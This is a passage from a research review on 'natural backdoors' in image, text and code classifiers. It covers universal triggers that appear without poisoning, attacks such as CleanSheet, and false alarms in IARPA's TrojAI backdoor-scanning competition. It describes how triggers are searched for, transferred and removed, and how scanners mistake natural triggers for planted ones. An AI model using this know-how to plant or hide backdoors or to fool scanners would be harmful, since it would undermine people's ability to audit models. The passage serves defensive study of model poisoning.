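The developers of either attack do not seem to have published a reply. Chen and colleagues had already conceded part of the point two months before *BackWeak* came out. In an appendix, they compare their trigger to a targeted UAP and suggest that its natural ability to transfer between accurate models may contribute significantly to the attack. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the tampering adds.

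### Planted and natural responses in one model

Wang and Zhao's 10-point limit divides triggers into two groups, but their results fall along a continuous scale. As they penalized the size of ADBA's trigger more heavily, the trigger's gain on a benign teacher fell from 85 points to 71, 55 and finally 0. When they strengthened BackWeak's trigger on ImageNet, raising its gain on the benign teacher from 7 to 21 points, the ASR on one type of student rose from 43% to 89%. A benign model's response to a trigger can therefore help a backdoor spread. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect when they optimized adversarial inputs and poisoned models together, as each made the other considerably more effective.

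Attempts to repair the models also suggest that the two parts can coexist. Wang and Zhao tried Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a model on a small set of clean images and then corrects its internal features. It reduced BackWeak's ASR on a CIFAR-10 teacher from 100% to 5.8%, close to the benign teacher's 4.9%, though accuracy fell from 88% to 71%. When Chen and colleagues applied the same repair to a SCAR teacher, the trigger still worked on 89% to 99.9% of images in the student models.

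Wang and Zhao explain that such repairs can remove a planted response but not a vulnerability that benign models already have. In the invented case, a perfect repair would lower the ASR from 95% to about 70%, and the trigger would still be dangerous. The question of whether someone planted that response has no simple yes or no answer, because poisoning strengthened one that already existed.

A fair experiment should report how often the poisoned model and a clean model trained in the same way choose the target class, with and without the trigger. For distillation attacks, it should report these rates for both the student and teacher models. It should also test fainter versions of the trigger. If the full-strength trigger already works on 99% of images in the clean model, poisoning can raise that rate by at most one percentage point, even if it makes the model respond to a much fainter pattern.

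## Surveys of ordinary downloaded models for natural backdoors

Researchers mostly trained the clean networks in controlled experiments themselves, whereas an auditor usually examines a model that somebody else trained and published. The main survey of such models is by Tao and colleagues, who found the small unplanted patch in the PyTorch network. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* first described the survey in 2022, and a revised version appeared at a security conference in 2024. Both versions report 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

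### A definition that leaves out the model's history

In the survey, a trigger is a function g that changes an input. A model f has a backdoor if four properties hold:

- Functionality means that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so the average loss L( f(x), y ) is at most a small number η.
- Exploitability means that the model assigns an input changed by g to the target class t.
- Trigger uniformity means that the same g works on most inputs from the victim class. Together with exploitability, it requires the average of L( f(g(x)), t ) over that class to be at most a small number τ.
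- Human perception stability means that g does not change how a person would classify the input. If f_h stands for the person's judgment, the average of L( f_h(g(x)), f_h(x) ) is at most a small number γ.

The last property allows a conspicuous trigger. A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to see, but people still recognize the sign.

Nobody can compute f_h, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace the last property with a limit on distance:

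Φ( h(g(x)), h(x) ) ≤ β

Here h converts the image into a representation, and Φ measures the distance between two images in that representation. For a patch, h leaves the image as it is and Φ counts the changed pixels. For a color filter, which changes every pixel, h uses a separate network to extract the image's features.

Tao and colleagues sorted eleven published attacks on image classifiers into four classes, according to whether distance is measured between pixels or extracted features, and by which norm. Class I limits the number of changed pixels (L0), Class II the overall size of the change across all pixels (L2), and Class III the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Class IV limits the L2 distance between extracted features. They grouped nine attacks on text models separately, for a total of 20.

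### The search and the sample

The search uses two general forms of trigger. The first is the usual mask and pattern, except that both may depend on the image:

g(x) = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ δ(x)

The second is for changes that affect the whole image, such as filters:

g(x) = Decoder( conv( Encoder(x) ) )

An existing encoder turns the image into features, one adjustable layer recombines them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the trigger, the search solves

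minimize over θ:  average over x of L( f(g(x)), t )  +  λk · ( Φ( h(g(x)), h(x) ) / β )ᵇ

where λ and k are weights and b is greater than 1. The second term rises steeply as the distance passes β. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that works, but this search accepts any pattern within the limit.

A natural backdoor counts as valid if it is no larger than the corresponding planted trigger. This is a sensible way to test whether an attacker could do without poisoning, but the rule sets no minimum ASR and allows a very large change wherever the planted trigger is very large.

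Tao and colleagues randomly chose 20 of the 36 ordinary ImageNet networks on the official PyTorch website and 20 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks from two popular GitHub repositories. These 40 networks have 34 different architectures. Another 14 text classifiers from a public library bring the total to 54, the number in the conference version. The preprint's count is 56 because it adds two models that analyze compiled programs, for which inserting five instructions was enough for an ASR above 80%. Both versions give the same total of 315 natural backdoors, so it is unclear whether that total ever included those two models.

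Tao and colleagues treat the models as clean because they trust the sources. They searched for universal triggers toward five or six random target classes per network, and for triggers between the classes in three to five random pairs. Most searches used 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet. A longer search would probably have found more natural backdoors, so the 315 they found is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

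### Results for image classifiers

The table gives the average ASR over the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

| Class | Planted attack imitated | All classes as victims | One victim class |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| I | Dynamic (patch that moves and varies with the image) | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| I | Input-aware (pattern and shape vary with the image) | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| I | Composite (half the image replaced) | 99.95% | 99.96% |
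| II | WaNet (slight warp) | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| II | Invisible (faint noise that varies with the image) | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| III | Blend (faint overlay) | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| III | Reflection (imitation of reflections in glass) | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| III | SIG (faint stripes) | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| IV | Filter (photo filter) | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| IV | DFST (sunrise style) | 89.78% | 96.64% |

These averages somewhat overstate how vulnerable a typical class is. For each network, Tao and colleagues report the highest ASR among the target classes they tried. They also calculate the universal rates over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%.

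Even so, the result for patches is strong. The best patch had an ASR above 75% on every CIFAR-10 network, and almost all the universal patches for ImageNet networks exceeded 80%. The small patch for the PyTorch network, a common design called VGG16, measures only about 22×22 pixels but has an ASR of 93.82%. Almost none of that ASR comes from images already in the target class, because an ImageNet test has 1,000 classes.

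The figure for composites is much weaker evidence. Replacing half of an image removes much of the evidence for the original class and leaves room for evidence of another, and Tao and colleagues say that a flip is unsurprising in this case. Composites also may not keep human perception stable, since a person shown half a car and half an airplane has no clear reason to answer "car". They differ from planted composite backdoors too. In the preprint's example, a planted backdoor makes the network classify a car image that also contains an airplane as a cat, whereas a natural composite can succeed just by filling half the picture with features of the target class. But the claim that every image classifier had a natural backdoor doesn't depend on composites, because patches alone come close to supporting it.

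Warps had the lowest success rate, at most 47% on any CIFAR-10 network with all classes as victims. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors of this type do not occur in practice. They attribute this to WaNet twisting lines in a very specific way that ordinary photographs never show. The preprint reports that the search recovered effective triggers from networks with planted backdoors of the various types, which is evidence against the low rate being a failure of the search. A warp that works on nearly every image may therefore be better evidence of tampering than a patch that does.

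The number of natural backdoors found also depends on how many kinds of trigger researchers look for. Tao and colleagues tried changing an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it. No planted attack in their list had used this kind of trigger. They found such a trigger for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with an average ASR of 89.40%. It looks like raindrops or ripples on water in the image.

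On the same downloaded models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches. The new search found 315, and much of the difference reflects its wider range, since it found triggers in all four classes. These counts record how many effective patterns each search produced. They are not false-positive rates, because a scanner such as Neural Cleanse reports a model only if one output class stands out from the rest.

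### Words that flip a text classifier

An optimizer can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel, so for the text models Tao and colleagues used two existing methods that represent each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then push the weights toward a single word. They found triggers of at most ten words for all 14 models, most with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. On models that sort news stories into four topics, triggers of two to six words had an ASR above 90%.

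The single word "tomatoes" made one film-review classifier misclassify 90% of the test reviews. The word was meant to make the model label positive reviews as negative. The 90% may include reviews that were already negative, which make up about half of the usual test sets. If so, the word flipped roughly four in five of the positive ones. Film reviews sometimes mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, so the model may have accidentally learned to associate the word with bad films, though nobody tested this.

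Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", seems less like a backdoor. Adding it to the start of a negative review made the model call the review positive. A reader would still see that the reviewer disliked the film, so the example meets the definition. But these are words of praise, which a sentiment classifier should count in the film's favor. The model errs by giving them far too much weight.

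### What the natural backdoors have in common

Tao and colleagues think the main cause of natural backdoors is the training data, because natural triggers carry over between networks trained on the same images. They searched for patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs, then tried them on five others. Most had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. The weakest was a universal change of style, which still worked on about half the test images in three of the networks.

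They also trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the data and searched for a patch between the same two classes in each. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked 81% to 96% of the time on the other two networks. Any two of these selections share about four fifths of their images, which weakens the test. Training on new photographs of the same classes would show more clearly whether the cause is this dataset or the way those classes usually look.

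Transfer also depended on architecture, since triggers made on two networks from one design family usually worked better within that family than outside it. The clearest difference was between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but a trigger made on the transformer had an ASR of 80.4% there and 72.4% on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognizable features of the target class, while the one from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels. So there seem to be at least two kinds of natural trigger, and the kind that resembles the target class transfers more easily between models.

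Tao and colleagues retrained one network several times, changing a single training setting each time, and tested the old triggers on each retrained network. Training on fewer images per step lowered the ASR by around 20%, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. The number of passes through the data and the size of each training step had little effect. These tests can't show that any setting makes a network safer, because a retrained network may resist the old trigger but have a different natural one, and Tao and colleagues did not search the retrained networks for new triggers.

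### Removing natural backdoors

Tools designed to remove planted backdoors did little against natural ones. Fine-pruning, for example, switches off neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the network, but the natural patches worked as well afterward as before. This makes sense if the patches exploit features that the network needs for its ordinary task, because the neurons that detect those features are active on clean inputs and fine-pruning doesn't switch them off.

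A method by Sun, Agarwal and Kolter first smooths a backdoored classifier and then recovers a pattern similar to the planted trigger. When Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean ImageNet network, the patterns it produced had an ASR of only about 2%. They count this as a failure to find natural backdoors. A search that finds planted triggers and misses natural ones would be ideal for an auditor checking whether a model was tampered with, but one clean network is far too little evidence that this method does this.

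Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small perturbations by including perturbed images in its training. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ImageNet networks trained this way, with increasingly large perturbations. With small training perturbations, natural patches still had an ASR above 70%. The patch became too large to count as a natural backdoor only in the most heavily protected network, whose ordinary accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal one. The results against style changes were erratic. The ASR fell to 20% in a mildly protected network whose accuracy was about 5 points lower than normal, but it was 60% in a more strongly protected one.

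Model hardening reduced accuracy less. During further training, it repeatedly searches for a natural trigger and adjusts the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Tao and colleagues tried it on one CIFAR-10 network, once with patches and once with style changes.

| Measure | Original network | Hardened with patches | Hardened with style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
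| ASR, patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| ASR, dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| ASR, input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| ASR, composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| ASR, DFST | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Each version helped most against the kind of trigger it trained on, and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. Hardening with patches also worked against the two other attacks that change few pixels, which supports grouping them in one class. Neither version had any effect on composites, though it is hard to see how a network could ignore half of an image and still classify it well. Hardening can therefore remove most of a clean network's natural patches with little loss of accuracy, but the owner has to harden the network separately against each kind of trigger.

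### Code models

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen et al., June 2026) reports a similar survey of language models that work with program code. The survey covers defect detection and code search, summarization and repair. The triggers are variable or function names. An attacker could rename a variable without changing what the program does, and a programmer could in principle pick a trigger name by accident.

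They searched for triggers in 44 combinations of model, task and target and concluded that natural backdoors are prevalent, but most of the triggers were weak. In defect detection, the triggers flipped 62% of UniXcoder's answers in one direction and 74% in the other, but only 3% and 10% of CodeT5's. In code summarization and repair, the ASR was usually below 10% and sometimes about 1%. Excluding code search, which uses a different measure, the trigger worked on more than half of the inputs in 3 of 38 combinations. The other 35 would not count as natural backdoors under the image survey's definition, which requires a trigger to flip most of the victim's inputs.

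Planted triggers were much stronger, with an ASR close to 100% on all three defect-detection models. They also shifted the inputs' internal representations further. In the last layer of the CodeBERT model, the average shift was 7.8 units for a planted trigger and 2.8 for a natural one. Inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code. Natural triggers flipped far fewer answers, so some of this difference may only reflect how well each trigger worked.

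Chen and colleagues think that natural triggers, unlike UAPs, come from real features of the training data. To test this, they looked for words that occur unusually often with a particular target. All the triggers they examined for code search and summarization contained at least one such word. Removing it weakened the trigger much more than removing another word, so bias in the data seems to contribute to natural triggers.

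The same experiments also give reasons to doubt the distinction. In code search, a trigger made of the five most biased words, without any optimization, worked only slightly better than five random words, so the optimizer's choice of combination evidently matters a great deal. One trigger for defect detection was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". The word "Choice" appears nowhere in that task's dataset, so the model can't have learned the full name as a shortcut from those examples.

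Some of the biased words are also reasonable evidence of what the code does. The trigger for searches containing "file" includes the word "filename", and the one for summaries containing "write" includes "Write" three times. Code with a variable called "filename" probably does deal with files. Chen and colleagues accept that the line between a natural backdoor and a legitimate feature is not always clear. They call a feature a backdoor when the model relies on it abnormally strongly, but do not say how strong that reliance has to be.

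Triggers transferred best between models trained on the same dataset, as they did for images. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and found triggers in the imitation. One trigger worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12% of the time, and two others did not transfer.

The most effective repair was to retrain the models on the triggers found by the search, paired with correct answers. In defect detection, this lowered the average ASR to 3% with little effect on accuracy. But the researchers tested the repaired models only on triggers from that search. When they restarted the search and excluded words already used, it found many different triggers of similar strength, so a repaired model may well have other triggers.

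### Triggers computed from clean training data

If natural triggers come largely from the data, an attacker with the data should be able to find them without access to the model. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called CleanSheet that does this. The attacker knows some of the victim's training images, perhaps because they come from a public dataset, but never sees or alters the victim's network.

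A network learns to associate each class with certain strong features, such as ears, tusks and a trunk for elephants. An attacker who poisons the training data adds another feature and makes it strong enough to outweigh the object in the picture. Ge and colleagues point out that the network already learns a strong link between some features and the target class from clean images of that class. An attacker who can extract those features and paste them onto other images doesn't need to add anything to the training data.

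The attack extracts the features by training substitute networks of four designs and running the Neural Cleanse search on all of them. A trigger made for one substitute often failed on the victim's network. To prevent this, the substitutes learn from whichever one is currently most accurate. The attack also repeatedly adjusts the trigger on each network in turn and averages the results. The aim is to keep only what the networks have in common.

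The researchers tested the triggers on 79 normally trained networks, 51 that they downloaded and 28 that they trained themselves. The average ASR was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), 91.8% on traffic signs and 95.0% on house numbers. For these datasets, they assumed the attacker had all the training data.

For ImageNet, the attacker had images from only 100 of the 1,000 classes. Ge and colleagues report an average success rate of 70.3%, counting an attack as successful if the target is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. If only the top class counts, as is usual, the average is about 43%, with a range of 15% to 60%. Access to one of the victim networks raised the success rate on that network from 54% to 99%. Knowing the data is therefore almost enough for small images, but on ImageNet access to the particular network still helps a lot.

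Like the other two groups, Ge and colleagues distinguish their triggers from UAPs. They argue that the size limit on a UAP forces it to use fragile features specific to one network, whereas their search can change pixels by any amount and so finds robust features that many networks share. This argument has some merit, and it fits the transformer trigger that resembled its target class and transferred well. But an adversarial patch can also change pixels by any amount, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that UAPs with a strict size limit transfer between networks too. CleanSheet also differs from the image survey on what causes the triggers. Tao and colleagues suspect that networks pick up accidental low-level features of the data, while Ge and colleagues attribute the triggers to the features that really define a class, and both could be right about different triggers.

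### What the word "backdoor" adds

Tao and colleagues contrast their backdoors with faint, untargeted UAPs, but that description fits only the original 2016 version of UAPs. One of the two papers they cite for UAPs, *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the target class. In an experiment meant to support the distinction, a defense certified against faint UAPs gave no protection against their natural patches. It would presumably also fail against an ordinary adversarial patch, for the same reason.

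The survey's natural patches are adversarial patches under another name, and a fixed faint overlay with a target class is a targeted UAP with a large size limit. The survey adds a wider range of triggers. A UAP applies the same array of numbers to every image, whereas a dynamic trigger or a change of style applies the same function, which may alter different images in different ways. This extension is useful, but "universal adversarial transformation" would describe it just as well as "natural backdoor".

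The argument for the term "backdoor" is an analogy with software. Security analysts call a flaw in a program a vulnerability whether a malicious developer planted it or somebody made a mistake, since an attacker can exploit it either way. According to the preprint, a fixed trigger is likewise just as exploitable whether or not anyone poisoned the model, and developers should look for both planted and natural backdoors before releasing a model.

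This is convincing as advice to developers, but it works less well as a defense of the word "backdoor". In software, that word usually means something that somebody put there on purpose, and "vulnerability" covers both deliberate and accidental flaws. The analogy therefore supports "natural vulnerability", the phrase that the TrojAI evaluators use.

The word "backdoor" also affects how people read a scan result. All 54 models in the survey have a backdoor by its definition, but Tao and colleagues believe that nobody tampered with any of them. If a scanner's report uses the same definition, "this model contains a backdoor" is probably true of most models on the internet and isn't evidence of wrongdoing by the people who trained the scanned model.

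## False alarms in the TrojAI scanning competition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Teams in the program scanned mixed sets of clean and poisoned models, so it provides more evidence on false alarms than most laboratory studies. In the second round, a single scanner could flag over 400 of 552 clean models, but only 2 of 72 were misjudged by at least half the teams.

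### How the competition worked

In TrojAI's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer and has to check it for backdoors before using it. Research teams under contract wrote scanners to do this, and the standards agency NIST tested the scanners in a series of rounds. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text models, object detectors, malware detectors and finally large language models. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for these rounds and planted backdoors in about half of them.

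Each detection round began with a public training set in which the poisoned models were labeled. NIST kept a test set hidden, and usually a holdout set too. Teams submitted their scanners as self-contained programs, NIST ran them on a machine without internet access, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the hidden models to the teams would have let people examine them by hand, when the goal was to develop automatic scanners. Teams could still submit about every 12 hours and adjust their scanners to improve their test scores. NIST could use the holdout set to check how much this had led to overfitting.

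A scanner returned the probability that a model was backdoored. The main score was initially cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 2.3, and 0.99 incurs 4.6. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, and the program later switched to AUC, which depends only on how the scanner ranks the models. Neither score is a false positive rate, which requires a threshold for raising an alarm.

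The evaluators knew that scanners could mistake universal perturbations for planted triggers, so they tried to make the models very accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. They hoped this would widen the difference between planted triggers and patterns an optimizer finds. For triggers meant to affect only one class, they also stamped the trigger on training images from other classes and left those labels correct. This taught the model the intended switch from one class to another and discouraged it from reacting to the trigger alone. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the program.

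### Natural triggers in round 2

NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* (2020) describes the models in the second round, which included 1,104 for training, half of them poisoned, and 144 hidden ones for testing. Each model classified images of invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads, with 5 to 25 classes per model. The triggers were either colored polygons on the sign or photo filters over the whole image, and they could affect one class, two classes or all of them.

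Two signs that a model classifies can look very similar, which is why Shen and colleagues added a symmetry test to K-Arm. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in clean model #123, whose two blue octagon classes differ only in a small central symbol. ABS turned one class into the other with a pattern resembling the second sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. In model #7, where the evaluators had planted a purple polygon as the trigger, ABS also recovered a pattern much smaller than the sign. The natural and planted patterns were too similar in size for either scanner to tell them apart.

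The pattern in model #123 is hard to call a flaw. A network that distinguishes the two octagons has to respond to the symbol, so drawing the other symbol on the sign should affect its answer. If the new symbol covers the old one, a person might also read the sign as the second class. The pattern would then not count as a natural backdoor under Tao and colleagues' definition, which requires that a person still see the input as its original class.

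According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models, or about 220, had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. They report that most teams in this round had many false positives and an AUC of no more than 0.80.

Besides similar classes, the range of trigger sizes caused false alarms. The planted polygons covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, or roughly 0.2% to 6% of the image, and a scanner has to allow patterns up to the largest size to be sure of catching them all. As Liu and colleagues raised the limit in ABS from 400 to 3,200 pixels, its false positives rose to over 400 of the 552 clean models. Even if ABS caught all 552 poisoned models at that limit, fewer than 58% of its alarms would be correct, in a set where half the models were poisoned. K-Arm's fixed size threshold involves the same tradeoff between missing large triggers and flagging clean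 models.

The round 2 models also lacked adversarial training, which later models had. The Purdue University team that developed EX-RAY writes in the final report that natural triggers are prevalent in models without it, such as those in round 2. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes all 1,008 training models in the next round as adversarially trained. Round 2 may therefore exaggerate the problem of false alarms for the rest of the competition. But ordinary downloaded classifiers usually lack adversarial training too, so round 2 is more relevant to someone scanning them.

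### Clean models that several teams misjudged

In the final report, the evaluators studied false alarms by looking for clean models that several scanners wrongly flagged. They took each team's best submission in a round, excluding any with too poor a cross-entropy score, and set the alarm threshold at a probability of 0.5. If no more than half the teams judged a clean model correctly, the evaluators called it a "natural vulnerability candidate", reasoning that several scanners may have reacted to a real weakness in the model.

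| Round | Type of model | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic signs | 50 | 7 (14%) |
| 2 | Traffic signs | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | Traffic signs | 144 | 11 (8%) |
| 4 | Traffic signs | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| 5 | Text | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| 6 | Text | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| 7 | Text | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| 8 | Text | 180 | 7 (4%) |
| 9 | Text | 216 | 22 (10%) |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 (11%) |
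| 11 | Traffic signs | 108 | 1 (1%) |
| 12 | PDF malware detection | 60 | 2 (3%) |

Over all twelve rounds, this comes to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The measure is coarse when few teams qualify, since with two teams a single mistake makes a model a candidate. In another analysis in the report, only two teams met the performance cutoffs for round 4.

The evaluators then checked whether the candidates had anything in common. For each recorded training setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random, same-sized groups of clean models. They considered a setting significant if the candidates differed more from the random groups than 95% of those groups differed from one another. They left out rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few candidates.

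In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test. The candidates tended to have been trained with the largest perturbations. On its own this is weak evidence, because testing twenty unrelated settings would produce about one such result by chance. But the candidates in round 5, a text round, also had stronger adversarial training on average. Half of them had been trained on just one of the eleven datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. The candidates in rounds 6 and 9 were similarly concentrated in one dataset.

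Reese and colleagues are cautious about these patterns, which did not appear in every round. Many models with the same settings caused no false alarms, and nobody confirmed that the candidates contained natural triggers. The grocery reviews might have created real weaknesses, or they might just have differed enough from the other text to cause scanner errors.

The association with adversarial training is surprising, because the evaluators had used this training to reduce confusion with natural patterns. Both findings could still be correct, because the analysis compares models within a round and can't show whether a round with adversarial training has fewer natural triggers than one without it. The evaluators also expected the training to make planted triggers harder to recover. A scanner might then have to accept weaker evidence to catch them and so flag more clean models, but nobody tested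 this explanation.

### Why the two counts for round 2 differ

NIST generated the models behind both figures (over 400 in 552 and 2 in 72) in the same way, so the models themselves probably explain little of the difference. The larger figure includes every clean model that ABS flagged when its size limit was loose, whereas the smaller includes only the clean models that most of the teams' best scanners wrongly flagged.

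The teams could have dealt with much of the problem before submitting those scanners, since they had 1,104 labeled models on which to choose size limits and thresholds. Reese and colleagues say that teams had to design filters to remove false positives. One such filter, EX-RAY, checks whether a trigger the scanner has found uses the same internal features that separate the two classes.

Another scanner, TopoTrigger, recovers several possible triggers from a model and measures their shape, color and effect on the labels. It then passes these measurements to a second classifier trained on models labeled clean or poisoned. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labeled models. Part of such a scanner's performance therefore comes from having many examples from the same source as the test models.

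Counting only shared mistakes also leaves out many individual ones. If three teams each wrongly flagged 20 of the 72 clean models, with no overlap between them, each would have a false positive rate of 28%, but the shared count would be zero. The real scanners' errors probably overlapped more than this, but the final report's scores for round 2 are consistent with many separate errors. The Purdue scanner's AUC was 0.91, so it rated a random clean model as more suspicious than a random poisoned one about 9% of the time. The Indiana University scanner, with an AUC of 0.71, did so about 29% of the time.

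The 3% in the table is therefore neither a typical team's false positive rate nor an estimate of how many clean models have natural triggers. The EX-RAY count, by contrast, is too high to represent competition entries, since no team trying to win would have submitted a scanner that flagged nearly three quarters of the clean models. But a scanner without a matching training set can't be tuned the same way, so its results could be closer to the EX-RAY count.

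### Searching the round 11 models for patches

The evaluators also looked directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign models from September 2022, which had adversarial training of varying strength. They searched for patches because teams mainly used trigger inversion for the polygon triggers and could usually detect the photo filters by other means.

They wanted patches that looked like triggers TrojAI might have planted. They had to change the program that generated the images, because an optimizer could not work backward through its random patch placement or its rain and fog effects. They then optimized each patch to make a model misclassify images of one sign and give the same wrong answer each time.

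Some patches were in the top right corner of the background and were 48, 32 or 16 pixels in size in a 256×256 image. Others were on the sign and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. The smallest patches on the sign most closely matched the planted polygons. The evaluators ran the search five times for each model and type of patch, with a new random start and a randomly chosen victim class.

Large patches in the background had a consistently high attack success rate, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Background patches of 16 pixels typically succeeded on less than 20% of images, although they worked well on a few models. Small patches on the sign did somewhat better, plausibly because they change the part of the image that matters most.

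To test whether any patch would work, the evaluators replaced the optimized contents with solid black, random noise or a traffic sign that the model had never learned. In the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign was much less effective than an optimized patch. These controls were more effective on the sign itself, where a large patch covers half or more of the sign. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%, while a black patch sometimes did better. The optimized patches always performed best, so hiding part of the sign can't account for most of their effect.

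Clean and poisoned models responded similarly, with a slightly lower average ASR on the poisoned ones. However, small and medium patches on the sign worked unusually well on one group of poisoned models. The evaluators examined the small patches in this group that had an ASR above 80%. When the victim class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to that trigger's target class, and most of those looked like the original polygon. When the victim class had no trigger, only 18% sent images to the target class of another planted trigger.

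The search rediscovered many planted backdoors without being given the triggers. One patch reproduced the effect of a photo filter. But the 73% figure seems to cover only patches that already worked well, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all planted triggers that the search can recover.

The evaluators then removed every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger. The success rates of the remaining patches were similar in clean and poisoned models for all six combinations of size and position. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that planting a trigger leaves the other classes largely unchanged. An auditor could not repeat this step because it requires knowing the planted triggers.

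### The gap between natural and planted patches

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural patches are less powerful than planted triggers, but a key sentence in their argument seems to contain an error. They write that no small patch on the sign "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" exceeded 80%, but they had just described recovered triggers with those labels that did. They probably left out a "not". The sentence would then mean that patches unrelated to a planted trigger never exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

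Even with that correction, 80% is only the highest figure from a fairly light search. The search made five attempts per type of patch on each model, all on randomly chosen victim classes, and a scanner that tried every pair of classes might find stronger patches. Tao and colleagues' survey found stronger patches on downloaded networks with ordinary training, so the 80% limit may not hold for them.

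The gap can also disappear when the scanner recovers only a rough copy of the trigger. This happened to the Purdue team in the object detection rounds, where models draw boxes around objects and label them. Attackers can train such a model to respond only to a very precise patch, and the team's recovered triggers then often had an ASR of 50–70%. Adversarial patches on naturally trained models could also exceed 50%, so the scanner had to use the model's confidence in individual boxes as well as the ASR to tell the two apart.

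Reese and colleagues infer from the patch experiment that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the program's metrics. But in their closing lessons, they write that such vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The two statements are compatible if the first is about whether "clean" and "poisoned" were meaningful labels. A scanner that flags a clean model because of a natural pattern is still wrong and should score lower.

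However, the evidence for the first statement comes from only one round. The experiment was meant to test whether clean models that are more vulnerable to patches also cause more false alarms. Round 11 was poorly suited to this because at least half the teams misjudged only 1 of its 108 clean models. Round 11 also included adversarial training, so its results cannot show that natural triggers were harmless in round 2, which had none.

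The evaluators prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model, though the report's executive summary still uses "natural trojans".

### Vulnerabilities without a patch

Natural vulnerabilities can exist without an optimized pattern. In an example from the final report, a model trained on aerial photographs learns that schools tend to have soccer fields. An army could then build a soccer field on a military base to make the model label the base as a school.

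The evaluators proposed a causal score for weaknesses of this kind. It takes images of one class and compares the model's error rates with and without some feature that should not affect the answer:

S = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p is the error rate on the n images with the feature, p′ is the rate on the n′ images without it, and p\* is the rate for both groups together. A score far from zero means the difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

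They tried the score on a vision transformer that sorted satellite images into about 60 categories with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those from the rest of the day. It was −15.5 for longitudes between 30° and 60° east, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere.

These scores don't necessarily indicate large effects, since even a small difference in error rates gives a high score if there are enough images. The evaluators also tried many ways of dividing the day and the map, and kept the division with the highest score. Interpreting the result causally requires assuming that the time, place, month and cloud cover are independent of one another and of the type of facility. This is doubtful for satellite images, because a satellite may pass over some regions only at certain hours. Reese and colleagues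 describe the analysis as exploratory, and leave for future work whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms.

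## Feature-level tests for whether a found trigger was planted

A search can find a small pattern that changes how a network classifies most images without showing why the network responds to it. Some researchers therefore examine which neurons the pattern affects to judge whether someone planted the response. No such test can always be right, because a planted feature and a natural one can be identical, but it could still correctly classify most of the triggers attackers use in practice.

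### Comparing neurons in EX-RAY

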